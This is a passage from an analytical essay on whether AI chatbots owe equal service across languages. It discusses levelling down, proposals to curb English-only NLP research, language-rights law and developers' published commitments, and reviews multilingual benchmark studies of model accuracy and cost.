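Such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, though. Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, simulated a product with 55 initial users, only five of them from a minority group. A simple model learned from the users' data, and each group grew in proportion to how well the model worked for it. The gap in accuracy widened even as more minority users joined. The data were artificial, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism is possible. If something similar happens with chatbots, group C has just 100 users partly because the system is wrong so often, and a developer that counts current users is treating its own bad service as a reason not to improve it.

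### Levelling down

Cutting everyone to 60% seems absurd, and Parfit turned this reaction into what he called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, it must be good in one way when the better off lose their advantage, even if nobody gains. An egalitarian who regrets that some people are blind and others sighted would have to see something good in making the sighted blind.

An automatic method for equalising performance can make a system's English worse without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, examined methods that adjust a system until some rate, such as the share of cancers it detects, is equal for all groups. Many of these methods equalise the rate partly by lowering it for the better-served group, even though this does nothing for the other group. In cancer screening, that means missing more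 tumours in one group just to make the detection rates equal.

They instead propose guaranteeing each group a minimum rate, which they call a minimum rate constraint, and they compared the two approaches on a standard dataset. When they required equal rates of favourable decisions for men and women, the men's rate fell. When they required only a minimum rate for each sex, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. However, levelling up typically lowers overall accuracy more than requiring equal rates does, for the same degree of equality.

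Mittelstadt and colleagues also recall a case from Jackson, Mississippi. When ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed all of them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. The city now treated black and white residents the same by providing pools to neither, but everyone understood that it objected to their swimming together. A company that withdrew its Swahili service in a similar spirit, after complaints about quality, would hardly have shown Equal Concern in Scanlon's sense.

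Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can reply, among other things, that levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) did not think this was enough, because a theory can be right about which outcome is better overall and still be wrong about what makes an outcome better. He thought it implausible that a loss that benefits no one could make an outcome better in any way.

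A bolder reply is that an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection can be resisted and gives no reason to abandon or seriously revise egalitarianism. Suppose a teacher who has always marked girls too harshly now marks everyone too harshly. The girls gain nothing, but some people will feel that one wrong has stopped, while others will see only more victims. It is hard to know how to settle this.

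The duty of equal service doesn't depend on whether inequality is bad in itself. Parfit distinguished egalitarians who think it is from those who think people sometimes owe each other equal treatment. The second group can hold that the worse off have a claim to be raised up but "no claim that others be brought down to their level". The argument from a serving role is of this second kind, because it concerns what a developer owes its users. It therefore gives no reason to object to a gap between the customers of two unrelated companies, though someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would still regret that gap.

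A loss in English is not levelling down if speakers of another language benefit from it. A model of a given size can learn only so much. Choudhury and Deshpande cite studies of models from around 2020 in which training on many languages at once slightly hurt those with the most text, and average performance began to fall once the number of languages passed a certain point. If English loses one point so that Swahili can gain ten, the dispute is again about how much weight to give each group's gains and losses.

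Levelling down can also be a tactic for securing better treatment for a disadvantaged group. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as helping their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could hold back a model that works well only for an advantaged group, which would give anyone who wants to sell it a reason to improve it for the others.

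### A year without English

Søgaard's proposal to curb research on English in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, is a useful test of these distinctions. By his account, about two thirds of the papers at the leading conferences deal exclusively with English, though estimates range from 50% to 90%. He discusses three measures, all modelled on climate policy. The field's main association could give laboratories limited, tradable quotas for work on English. It could penalise such work with higher conference fees, lower review scores or exclusion from awards. Or it could impose the ban that his paper's title suggests, with its conferences rejecting all papers on English models without review for one year. He would apply the same measures to research that relies on narrow groups of test users or annotators. He thinks the ban is perhaps the least intrusive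 way to start but leaves the choice to his colleagues.

Under this approach, English speakers would forgo some improvements for a while, but existing systems would not get worse. Søgaard expects the harm to be small because the field adapts quickly. He accepts only special needs as a justification for the imbalance, and rejects the usual excuses, such as that English is where the opportunities are or that laboratories may study what they like. He also distrusts Rawls's standard, which permits inequality that benefits the worst off, because its defenders can always claim that research on English will eventually help other languages, a claim that is very hard to check.

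The bigger problem is that a ban on English doesn't direct anyone to the languages that need work most. In the worked example, a developer that cared about total benefit but was forbidden to improve A would improve B, for 3,000 user-points, and C would still get nothing. Researchers barred from working on English could turn to Chinese or German, where data are plentiful, and do nothing for Wolof. Søgaard notes that the field's main conference accepted 702 papers in 2022 and that as many papers on other languages would be a big step, but that depends heavily on which languages. He expects that some people would just translate an English dataset by machine, but thinks a ban would help anyway. A charge that rose with the amount of existing work on a language would do more to steer researchers towards neglected languages, but even that would affect a company only if it cared about publishing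 at these conferences.

### Equal effort or equal results

A developer may say that it owes its users equal effort but can't promise equal results. A teacher who gives every pupil the same attention has favoured nobody, even if the pupils' marks differ. Parfit describes a view that supports this. On that view, if we distribute things equally only to avoid partiality, and we have plainly tried to do so but our procedure has innocently failed, we have no reason to correct the result.

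Equal effort can mean equal spending per user or per language. If the developer in the example spends the same amount on each user, A gets ten sixteenths of the budget, B five and C one. Assuming that gains are proportional to spending, A gains 2.5 points, B about 1.9 and C about 1.3, so the largest gap grows from 32 points to about 33. If the developer spends the same amount on each language, C gains 6.7 points and the gap shrinks to about 27. Equal spending per user disadvantages small languages because many costs are fixed. A set of test questions about medicines costs at least as much to write in Luo as in English, however few people will benefit.

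Choudhury and Deshpande distinguish luck from work. A model trained mostly on English will do better in Dutch than in Japanese because Dutch resembles English, which is luck. Labelled data exist because somebody did the work or paid for it. On one view they describe, a gap between languages is acceptable only if it reflects a difference in the work put into them. This rule sensibly avoids penalizing a language for its grammar, but it is a poor justification for the gaps that remain, because speakers mostly have no say in how much researchers spend on their language. A woman in Dodoma doesn't deserve a worse answer just because few companies bought Swahili data.

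Requiring equal results at any cost would also be unreasonable, because gaining the last few points for a very small language could use up the whole budget. A developer with a duty to serve people within reasonable cost has to look first at results and then at what it would cost to improve them. That will usually mean spending more per user on the languages it serves badly, and stopping when further gains become very expensive. Its past effort matters mainly as evidence of whether further gains are already that expensive.

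### What a score leaves out

All four standards assume that q(g) measures the right thing. Mor questions this, drawing on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, for whom justice means that everyone can take part in social life as a peer. Accuracy scores belong to the first of three elements in Fraser's account, distribution, which concerns resources and opportunities. The other two are recognition, which concerns whether institutions treat a group's culture as having equal standing, and representation, which concerns who has a say in decisions.

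Suppose the developer closes the gap between A and C by translating every question into English and every answer back, which raises C's accuracy to 92%. Mor argues that such translation is useful but cannot bring recognition, because people benefit only by assimilating to the dominant language, and because material that originates in English may not reflect their own topics and values. How much this matters surely depends on the question. Somebody who has swallowed twenty tablets needs the right answer quickly and has no reason to care whether it passed through English. But if a pupil in Dar es Salaam asks about Swahili poetry and gets an accurate summary of what English-speaking critics think of it, she has a reasonable complaint, even though the answer would be scored as correct.

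On representation, Fraser argues that everyone affected by an institution has standing to make claims about it, wherever they live. Mor observes that AI companies lack accessible procedures for speakers of marginalised languages to complain about poor performance, whereas social networks such as Facebook have ways to contest their decisions. Representation also matters for the formal standards, because mathematics alone doesn't determine the threshold, the weights or the test questions, so somebody has to choose them. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that people should settle acceptable levels of harm through local discussion. Consultation may not resolve who gets the budget, since B's speakers and C's speakers may both want it, but the developer would at least learn whether its test covers anything they care about.

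### Safety, accuracy and style

For safety, a guaranteed minimum makes the most sense. Failing to recognise an overdose is dangerous in any language, even if the system also does badly in English. The developer needs at least two minimum standards, one for dangerous answers and one for over-refusal, because a system that refused every medical question in Swahili would meet the first by giving no answers. The two standards can differ in strictness. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, some errors have worse consequences than others, and doctors treat suspected rabies even after a negative test because missing a real case would be so serious.

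Safeguards against misuse are a special case because someone who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever language has the weakest ones. The lowest score therefore affects everyone's safety, and even a utilitarian has good reason to raise it first.

For ordinary accuracy above the safety floor, priority with published weights seems the most defensible standard, because it lets large gains for the badly served outweigh small gains for the well served while still counting how many people benefit. Parity matters more when users compete. An English speaker's better answer about paracetamol does not harm a Swahili speaker, but if both use the system to apply for the same scholarship, the English speaker's better letter hurts the Swahili speaker's chances. Levelling down would then benefit the Swahili speaker, so the usual objection that it benefits no one is much weaker.

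Style is harder to rank. A degree of bluntness that suits readers in Berlin may offend readers in Tokyo, and there is no common scale for equalising the two. Harry Frankfurt's idea of having enough, which varies with people's aims and circumstances, fits style better than parity does.

The paracetamol example involves none of these trade-offs, because nobody else would lose if the Iranian got the full answer. Parity, priority and total benefit therefore all support giving it to her. A guaranteed minimum might not, because her curt answer may still have contained the correct dose. A developer that guaranteed only a minimum could keep its promise and still give her worse answers because of her nationality.

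## What the law, the professions and AI developers have promised

Long before chatbots, lawmakers and professional bodies had to decide what officials, interpreters, telephone companies and librarians owe to people who speak another language or live somewhere remote. Their rules show what societies have been willing to demand of those who provide a service, though they don't settle what is morally owed. Societies have usually demanded an answer or an adequate service, and only rarely a service as good as everybody else's. AI law has added little so far. Developers' promises mostly concern discrimination between users, so they would help the Iranian in the paracetamol example more than the Swahili speaker.

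### The right to an answer

Under Article 41(4) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone may write to the EU's institutions in one of the languages of its treaties and "must have an answer in the same language". This right applies regardless of nationality, so an Iranian living in Toronto could write to the European Commission in Maltese. Article 41 is about good administration, and its first paragraph entitles every person to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time.

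The EU has 24 treaty languages. They include Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Catalan, which has roughly nine million, or Arabic and Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak. The list depends on which states joined and what they asked for. It bears little relation to the supply of digital text, which is plentiful for Catalan and scarce for Maltese. Catalan speakers therefore probably get better answers from chatbots than Maltese speakers do, even though they lack a right that Maltese speakers have.

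Article 41(4) doesn't require an answer in Maltese to be as full as one in French. The European Court of Justice confirmed limits to the EU's language guarantees in 2003, when it ruled against Christina Kik, a Dutch trade mark lawyer. The EU's trade mark office accepted applications in any official language, but applicants had to name English, French, German, Italian or Spanish as a second language for possible disputes. Kik named Dutch, and the office rejected her application. The court held that EU citizens have no general right to a version in their own language of everything that might affect them, and accepted that a public body may weigh its users' convenience against the cost.

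### Meaningful access in the United States

In the early 1970s, San Francisco's schools had about 2,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who did not speak English. About 1,000 of them received extra English lessons, and the other 1,800 sat in classes they could not follow. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the school district. Justice William Douglas wrote that "there is no equality of treatment merely by providing students with the same facilities" and the same books, teachers and curriculum, because pupils who do not understand English get nothing out of them.

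The ruling rested on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It applies to a private hospital that takes such money as well as to a city school, but not to a company that takes none. The court listed no languages and prescribed no remedy, so the district could teach the children English, teach them in Chinese or find some other way. Justice Harry Blackmun added that the number of children affected was central to the case for him, and that he might decide differently about a single child who spoke only German or Polish.

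Later in 1974, Congress required schools to take "appropriate action" against language barriers. A federal appeals court interpreted this requirement in *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), a case from Texas. A school must choose a programme that experts consider sound, give it enough staff and materials, and change it if pupils still can't overcome the barrier after the programme has had a fair chance to work. This test sensibly combines effort and results, because an honest attempt is enough at first but not after years in which the pupils learn nothing.

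In *Lau*, the Supreme Court treated the effect on the pupils as discrimination, regardless of what the district intended. This resembles the causal reading of impartiality, but the Court has since moved closer to the reasons reading. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's decision to hold its driving test only in English, it held that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals cannot sue to enforce agencies' rules against unintended effects.

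Federal agencies could still enforce those rules themselves, and an executive order Bill Clinton signed in 2000 pushed them to do so. It required agencies and the bodies they fund to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to services. Under Justice Department guidance, the amount of help required depended on how many such people a programme served, how often they used it, how important it was to their lives and what the help would cost.

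The general duty is now much weaker. In March 2025 Donald Trump revoked Clinton's order and declared English the country's official language. Agencies may still offer other languages, but that July the Justice Department issued guidance on minimising multilingual services it considered non-essential. In December 2025 the department removed the ban on unintended discriminatory effects from its Title VI rules. These changes did not repeal Title VI or the statutes on schools and health care, so people who speak little English still have more protection in those settings than when applying for, say, a fishing permit.

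### Interpreters

When someone's liberty is at stake, the law usually protects speakers of any language. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles a defendant who cannot understand or speak the language of the court to a free interpreter, which was the right at issue in Cuscani's case. In *Kamasinski v. Austria* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities may also have to check that the interpretation is adequate. A 2010 EU directive requires interpretation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and entitles defendants to complain if it isn't. It does not require that the defendant be able to follow the trial as easily as a native speaker would.

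American hospitals and insurers that take federal money have a similar duty under the Affordable Care Act. Rules the government issued in 2024 require them to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English meaningful access, including free, accurate and timely help from qualified interpreters. A hospital may not rely on a patient's child to interpret, except in a few situations such as emergencies.

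The same rules require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, or if accuracy is essential. A hospital therefore could not hand out machine-translated dosing instructions in Swahili without that review. It is less clear how the rule applies to a chatbot that writes its answer directly in Swahili, since there is no original text to check the answer against and the patient reads it within seconds. The general duty to provide accurate help would presumably still apply.

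### Post, telephones and libraries

Postal and telephone companies have long had to serve places where they lose money. British law requires Royal Mail to deliver letters throughout the country at a uniform price, so a letter from London to Shetland costs the sender no more than one to the next street. The EU's postal directive requires an identical service for users in comparable conditions. In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 made it a principle that people in rural areas and others that are expensive to serve should have services and prices "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in those areas.

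These rules concern where people live, not which language they speak, but they come closer to requiring equal service than most language rights do. They also bind private companies, so the duty of equal service isn't limited to public bodies. But governments impose this duty by law on particular companies, often giving them a subsidy or another privilege in return, and chatbot companies have no such arrangement with governments.

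Postal pricing may offer the more useful lesson. Uniform postage spreads the cost of remote addresses over everyone who sends letters, whereas a price per token charges the extra cost of Amharic to the people who write in it. A developer could spread that cost without changing its tokeniser by charging less per token for Amharic. A flat monthly subscription already spreads some of it, although Amharic speakers may reach the usage limits sooner.

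Librarians have made the most ambitious promise. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Clark and colleagues, 2025) quotes the American Library Association's code of ethics, which opens by promising "the highest level of service to all library users". This includes equitable access and accurate, unbiased and courteous responses to all requests. The code excludes no language, but the association does not enforce it with penalties.

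Librarians often fall short of equal service. Wang and colleagues describe a 2006 audit in which enquiries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names received less complete and less courteous replies than those signed with Caucasian-sounding names. When they sent similar emails to six language models, they found no evidence of different treatment by race or ethnicity, and only slight stereotyping of women in one model. The result is encouraging about differential treatment, but the emails were all in English, so it doesn't show how well the models would have served someone writing in Spanish.

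### How rarely the law demands equal quality

Canada has gone furthest towards equal quality between languages. *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009) concerned federal support for economic development in a partly French-speaking area of Ontario. The Supreme Court held that federal services in English and French must be of equal quality, and that this may require different content for each community, because their needs may differ. But it observed that services could be equally poor in both languages without breaching the duty of linguistic equality. The duty therefore sets no minimum quality, and a government would have to promise one separately.

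| Duty | Who is bound | Which languages | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 41(4) | EU institutions | 24 treaty languages | An answer |
| US Title VI, as applied in Lau | Recipients of federal money | No list, though numbers may matter | Access to the service in practice |
| Interpreters in EU criminal courts | Member states | Any | Quality sufficient for a fair trial |
| US health-care rules of 2024 | Hospitals, insurers and others that take federal money | Any | Meaningful access and accurate help |
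| US universal telephone service | Regulators and telephone companies | Not about language | Comparable service and prices |
| Canada's Official Languages Act | Federal institutions | English and French | Equal quality |
| American Library Association's code | Librarians, by their own undertaking | None excluded | The highest level of service for all |

Most of these duties apply to public bodies or organisations that take public money, and most set a minimum standard. For routine business, lawmakers tend to list the languages covered. In courts and hospitals, where someone can lose their liberty or life through a misunderstanding, the laws cover any language but require only adequate help. None of these laws requires equal quality in more than two languages.

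The precedents strongly support a guaranteed minimum for medical and legal questions, but only weakly support parity across dozens of languages. Lawmakers may have kept their lists of languages short because each extra language meant hiring more people. Cost is a weaker reason to limit the languages an AI model answers in, since a single model can answer in a hundred, but developers still have to pay for data and testing to make the answers good in each language.

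### What AI law requires

In *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, Olofsson (2025) writes that the EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to report or guarantee performance across the languages of the people affected, "except in limited consumer-facing cases". The Act's text largely supports her, but the main exception is for high-risk systems rather than consumer products.

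The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, to document such things as a model's design, the forms of input it accepts, and how they trained and tested it. It does not require them to break down test results by language. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for this has a field for the data's linguistic characteristics. Outsiders may therefore learn which languages went into a model but not how well it works in them.

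The Act's high-risk systems include software that marks exams, ranks job applicants, decides who gets public benefits or sorts emergency calls. Providers must use data that is sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where the system will operate, and must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" the system is intended for use on. Speakers of a language could well be such a group. A company that sells software for sorting emergency calls in Brussels should probably report performance separately for French and Dutch speakers, and arguably for Arabic speakers too. But the Act does not mention languages here, and "when appropriate" gives the provider a good deal of discretion. A general chatbot that answers a question about paracetamol would normally fall outside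 the high-risk category.

Olofsson wants developers to disclose accuracy and safety results for every language they claim to support, and regulators to withhold approval for high-stakes uses where a model scores below a set minimum. She also wants governments to buy only systems that have proved reliable in the languages the public uses. The last proposal is probably the easiest to carry out, because a government can put this condition into its contracts without waiting for a new AI law.

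### The New Delhi commitments

The most direct promise about languages is one of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) describes it as a commitment to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations so that AI "works effectively across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". The other commitment is to share anonymised information about how people use AI.

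Press reports disagree about who made these commitments. The Statesman reports that the participating nations agreed to them. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) quotes the responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, crediting leading AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam. The minister's version is more plausible, since Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes leaders of technology organisations joining the prime minister on stage to formalise the commitments.

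The commitments are voluntary. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the one on multilingual testing the first of its kind and a "massive step forward", but they worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. As announced, it covers testing but sets no minimum score, so a company could find that its assistant is poor at Hausa and release it anyway. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results and let independent researchers run their own tests.

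They also doubt that existing tests are good enough. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of test questions. A health test translated from English into an Indian language may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West.

### What developers say about their own models

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It includes "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" in a list of values for Claude to weigh when they conflict, which fits Anthropic's general preference for judgement over strict rules. Anthropic concedes that one advantage of rules is that people can spot violations more easily. That matters for the Iranian user, who would find it hard to show that a model had given too little weight to treating her equally.

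Anthropic also has Claude reply in the user's language by default. Like Article 41(4), this covers the language of the answer but not its quality, though a default is weaker than a right. The company also asks Claude to make clear where its help falls short rather than pass off weaker work as its best. A model would violate this if it gave the Iranian a thinner answer than it could have and didn't say so. The Swahili speaker benefits only if the model can detect that its answer is weak, and often it can't. She is better protected if she mentions the twenty tablets, because Claude should direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business that deployed it.

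OpenAI has a firmer but narrower rule. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, has a section called "Uphold fairness". The rule is root-level, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. Under it, the assistant should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When it helps users make decisions, it shouldn't discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits, unless law or context requires it.

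In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a score out of five for a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, and then for the identical proof by a student named Maria. Giving Mike 5 and Maria 4.5 violates the rule. The rule is very close to Hooker's idea of impartiality, but it is much less explicit about the people the assistant serves than about the people it judges, such as Mike and Maria. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that the assistant "should treat all demographics equally", which would cover the Iranian. That sentence is in a section about style that has a lower level of authority, so explicit instructions from a business or a user can override it.

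In another of OpenAI's examples, someone who asks in Korean whether all lives matter should simply get the answer yes, while a user in the United States who has been discussing Black Lives Matter should also learn how people have used the phrase as a slogan. OpenAI treats the language as a clue to what the user needs to know. That is reasonable, but the same kind of inference becomes dangerous when a model guesses from a woman's language what sort of abuse she should tolerate.

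OpenAI also commits to giving users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". It makes no exception for any language, so on a natural reading the commitment covers a Swahili speaker who has taken an overdose. This is the closest the document comes to a guaranteed minimum, though OpenAI doesn't define "trustworthy" or set a test for it.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the fairness rule. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", where a duty to warn people about languages the model handles poorly would fit naturally.

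OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do, and explains that it covers the behaviour OpenAI wants but not every detail of how to produce it. This limits what any such document can do about languages. A model can follow an instruction to ignore nationality, but improving its Swahili would require the company to commit to what data it buys, what it tests and what it refuses to release.

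In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to try to avoid unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to sensitive characteristics. Its list of these characteristics included race, gender and nationality, but not language. The February 2025 version drops the list and refers to avoiding "unfair bias" through design, testing, monitoring and safeguards.

None of these documents commits the company to equally accurate answers in every language the model accepts, or to a minimum score below which it would withdraw a language or delay a release. They also do not commit it to prices that do not depend on how a tokeniser splits the user's words, or to a procedure for complaining about poor service in a language, like the one defendants in EU courts have when an interpreter is bad. Developers sometimes publish test scores by language, but they present them as product information and do not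 undertake to reach any particular score.

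## Tests of accuracy and cost across languages

Developers promise little about how well their systems work in each language, so users and buyers have to rely on tests. In 2026 tests, the strongest commercial models answered exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but cheaper models and most open-weight models still did much worse in small languages. The same task usually costs more in other languages than in English. Most of the world's languages do not appear in any of the main tests.

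### Three ways to test a language

Most multilingual tests are translated multiple-choice exams such as MMLU. Researchers compare how often a model picks the right answer in each language. Since the questions are the same everywhere, a low score in Swahili can't mean that the Swahili exam was harder. But it can mean that the translation was bad. Suppose a model would get a share *a* of well-translated questions right, the translator has spoiled a share *e* of the questions, and the model can only guess among four answers to those. Its measured score is then

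*m* = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × 0.25

If *a* is 93% and *e* is 10%, the measured score is about 86%, so the test would show a seven-point gap for a model that is equally good in both languages.

Translated tests can also hide a gap in quality between languages. Besides their American subject matter, translated questions often keep English sentence structure, which suits a model that learned mostly from English text. Exam questions also lack the misspellings and mixed languages found in real users' writing.

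Other tests use questions originally written in each language. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. MILU covers ten Indian languages and English, and asks about Indian culture as well as general subjects. These tests avoid many translation errors and cover more of what local people need to know. However, if the Greek and Tamil questions are different, a lower score in Tamil may only mean that the Tamil exam was harder. Such tests are therefore better for comparing models in one language than for comparing a model's performance across languages.

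Exams of either sort mostly measure what a model can recall, and it may have seen the questions during training. Interactive tasks, such as games, avoid part of this problem. The model has to reach a goal over several turns, and a program checks by fixed rules whether it succeeded. Because there are no reference answers, researchers need to translate only the instructions and a few word lists. These tasks resemble conversation more than exams do, but few people use a chatbot mainly to play games, and a badly translated instruction can make a task impossible.

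### Fourteen games in thirty languages

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages: the EU's 24 official languages plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In Taboo, for instance, a model has to describe a word without using certain related words. In Deal or No Deal, players negotiate over how to divide a set of items. Each model played against copies of itself, 400 times per language, which came to about 108,000 episodes. (Chinese had only 380, because Wordle needs five-letter words.)

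A program ran the games and stopped any episode in which a player ignored the rules about how to reply. The score is the share of episodes completed multiplied by the average quality of play in them. In English, GPT-5.4 completed 98.1% of its episodes with an average quality of 93.6, so it scored 91.8. The table gives scores for six of the models and the cost, at list prices, of playing all the games in English and in Irish.

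| Model | English | Spanish | Romanian | Irish | Maltese | Cost, English | Cost, Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 | $24.70 | $53.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 | $30.60 | $82.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 | $5.22 | $17.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 37.8 | 64.3 | $2.67 | $5.10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 45.1 | 36.0 | 19.3 | 12.3 | $2.00 | $1.95 |
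| Gemma 4 (26B) | 50.6 | 52.9 | 43.0 | 16.9 | 34.2 | $0.52 | $1.00 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the only commercial models in the test, beat all seven open-weight models in every official EU language. Among these languages, GPT-5.4 scored lowest in Romanian, at 80.7% of its English score, and Opus 4.8 scored lowest in Spanish, at 83.0%. Every open-weight model scored lowest in Irish or Maltese, at between 10.7% (Apertus, a small Swiss model) and 61.7% (GLM-5.2) of its English score.

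The low scores in Spanish and Romanian seem at least as likely to come from faults in those versions of some games as from a real weakness in the languages. It is hard to believe that Opus 4.8 is better at Maltese than at Spanish, because two large public collections of web text each hold fewer than two billion words of Maltese. Both commercial models also did badly in Romanian, which has far more text than Maltese or Irish. Hakimov and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate the games and Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the translations. Native speakers then checked the German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian versions, and the team applied their corrections to all 30 languages. No native speaker checked the Spanish, Romanian, Irish or Maltese versions, which produced the lowest scores.

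The evidence that the open-weight models fail is more convincing for Irish and Maltese. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher with the same Maltese files than it did in English, so faulty files can hardly explain Mistral Large 3's Maltese score of 12.3. OpenAI and Anthropic made the models that prepared the games as well as the two top-scoring models, and a model may follow instructions more easily if a closely related model wrote them. This might exaggerate the commercial models' lead, but it doesn't explain why Mistral Large 3 did so much better in Danish, where it scored 44.8.

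The study has other limits. Each model played the games only once in each language, with some randomness in its replies, so small differences between scores mean little. The study has no human score for comparison, and it leaves out EU-funded models such as EuroLLM, which might have done better in the smaller European languages. Skill at these games is also only part of being a good assistant. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, came third in the English games but 91st on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

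Among the open-weight models, scores rose with the amount of web text available in a language (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match). For the two commercial models, the correlation was close to zero. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal performance is achievable, but not from public web text alone. OpenAI's strong results in Maltese weaken the common excuse that nobody could serve speakers of such a language well. The same can't be inferred for Luo or Wolof, because the study includes no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

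### What the same task costs

Across all models, the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. The extra cost remains even where the quality gap has closed. GPT-5.4 played as well in Maltese as in English, but the games cost 34% more, so a dollar bought about three quarters as many points. Opus 4.8 cost 2.7 times as much in Irish as in English and scored lower, so a dollar bought about a third as many points as in English. All the other languages cost more than English on GPT-5.4, and all except Chinese did on Opus 4.8.

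Counting tokens per word exaggerates the extra cost of using Finnish and Estonian, as it does for Swahili. Hakimov and colleagues count roughly twice as many tokens per word in both as in English, and infer that speakers of these languages pay roughly twice as much for the same task. But in their own cost figures, running the games with GPT-5.4 cost only 22% more in Finnish than in English, and 26% more in Estonian.

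A model can also cost less in a language because it fails sooner. Mistral Large 3 cost slightly less in Maltese than in English, but a game uses few tokens if the program ends it early.

The choice of model probably matters more than the tokeniser. A public office in Greece could use GLM-5.2, which scored 69.9 in Greek for just under $10, instead of Opus 4.8, which scored 75.5 for about $50. The best open-weight model scored only 40.5 in Irish, so an office that serves people in Irish would have to pay $53.80 for GPT-5.4 to provide good service. Speakers of small languages can therefore pay more because the cheaper models don't work well enough in their languages.

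### Open-ended advice

Much of what people ask chatbots has no right answer, unlike the questions in games and exams. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real questions people had asked chatbots. A model translated these from English into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small and medium-sized models answered each question ten times in each language, and another model, Cohere's Command A, graded the 6,000 answers from 1 to 5. All five models scored highest in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

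The original Hindi answers seem to have scored lower because they were worse in substance, not because the grader preferred English. Jain and Chopra tested this by translating some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English, then having the model grade them again. The answers that started out in English still scored higher, even though the grader now read them in Hindi and read the others in English.

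This is a clever check, but it covers only Hindi and English. The grader could still have been unreliable in Swahili or Hebrew, and no human graded the answers. Poor answers in Swahili, for example, could also come from questions garbled by machine translation. The study is good evidence that smaller models give worse advice in some languages, but it used only 20 questions and tested no large commercial model, so it is weak evidence of how much worse the best models' advice is in those languages.

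Jain and Chopra also found that language affected which culture an answer assumed, though the questions contained no cultural details. They translated all the answers into English and had a model label each as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish in outlook. For most answers, the label matched the language of the question. They also tested Qwen3-14B on factual questions about 29 regions in six languages. Changing the language of the question affected the model's accuracy on each region much more than adding random characters to the text did.

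They call this an entanglement of language and culture and argue that it lowers the quality of answers. It surely does for users who live abroad, like the Chinese speaker in Milan with a question about a rental contract. But most people who write in Hindi live in India, and for them an Indian answer to a vague question is often better than a Western one. The study doesn't show how much of the drop in quality came from assuming the wrong country and how much came from the model being weaker in Hindi. Researchers could separate the two causes by stating the user's country in every question and measuring how much of the gap remained.

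### African and South Asian languages in system cards

Developers usually publish a document called a system card with each new model, and some cards include scores by language. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported how far a model's accuracy fell in several low-resource languages for the first time. It used Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, and also tested two competitors' models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in some of these languages.

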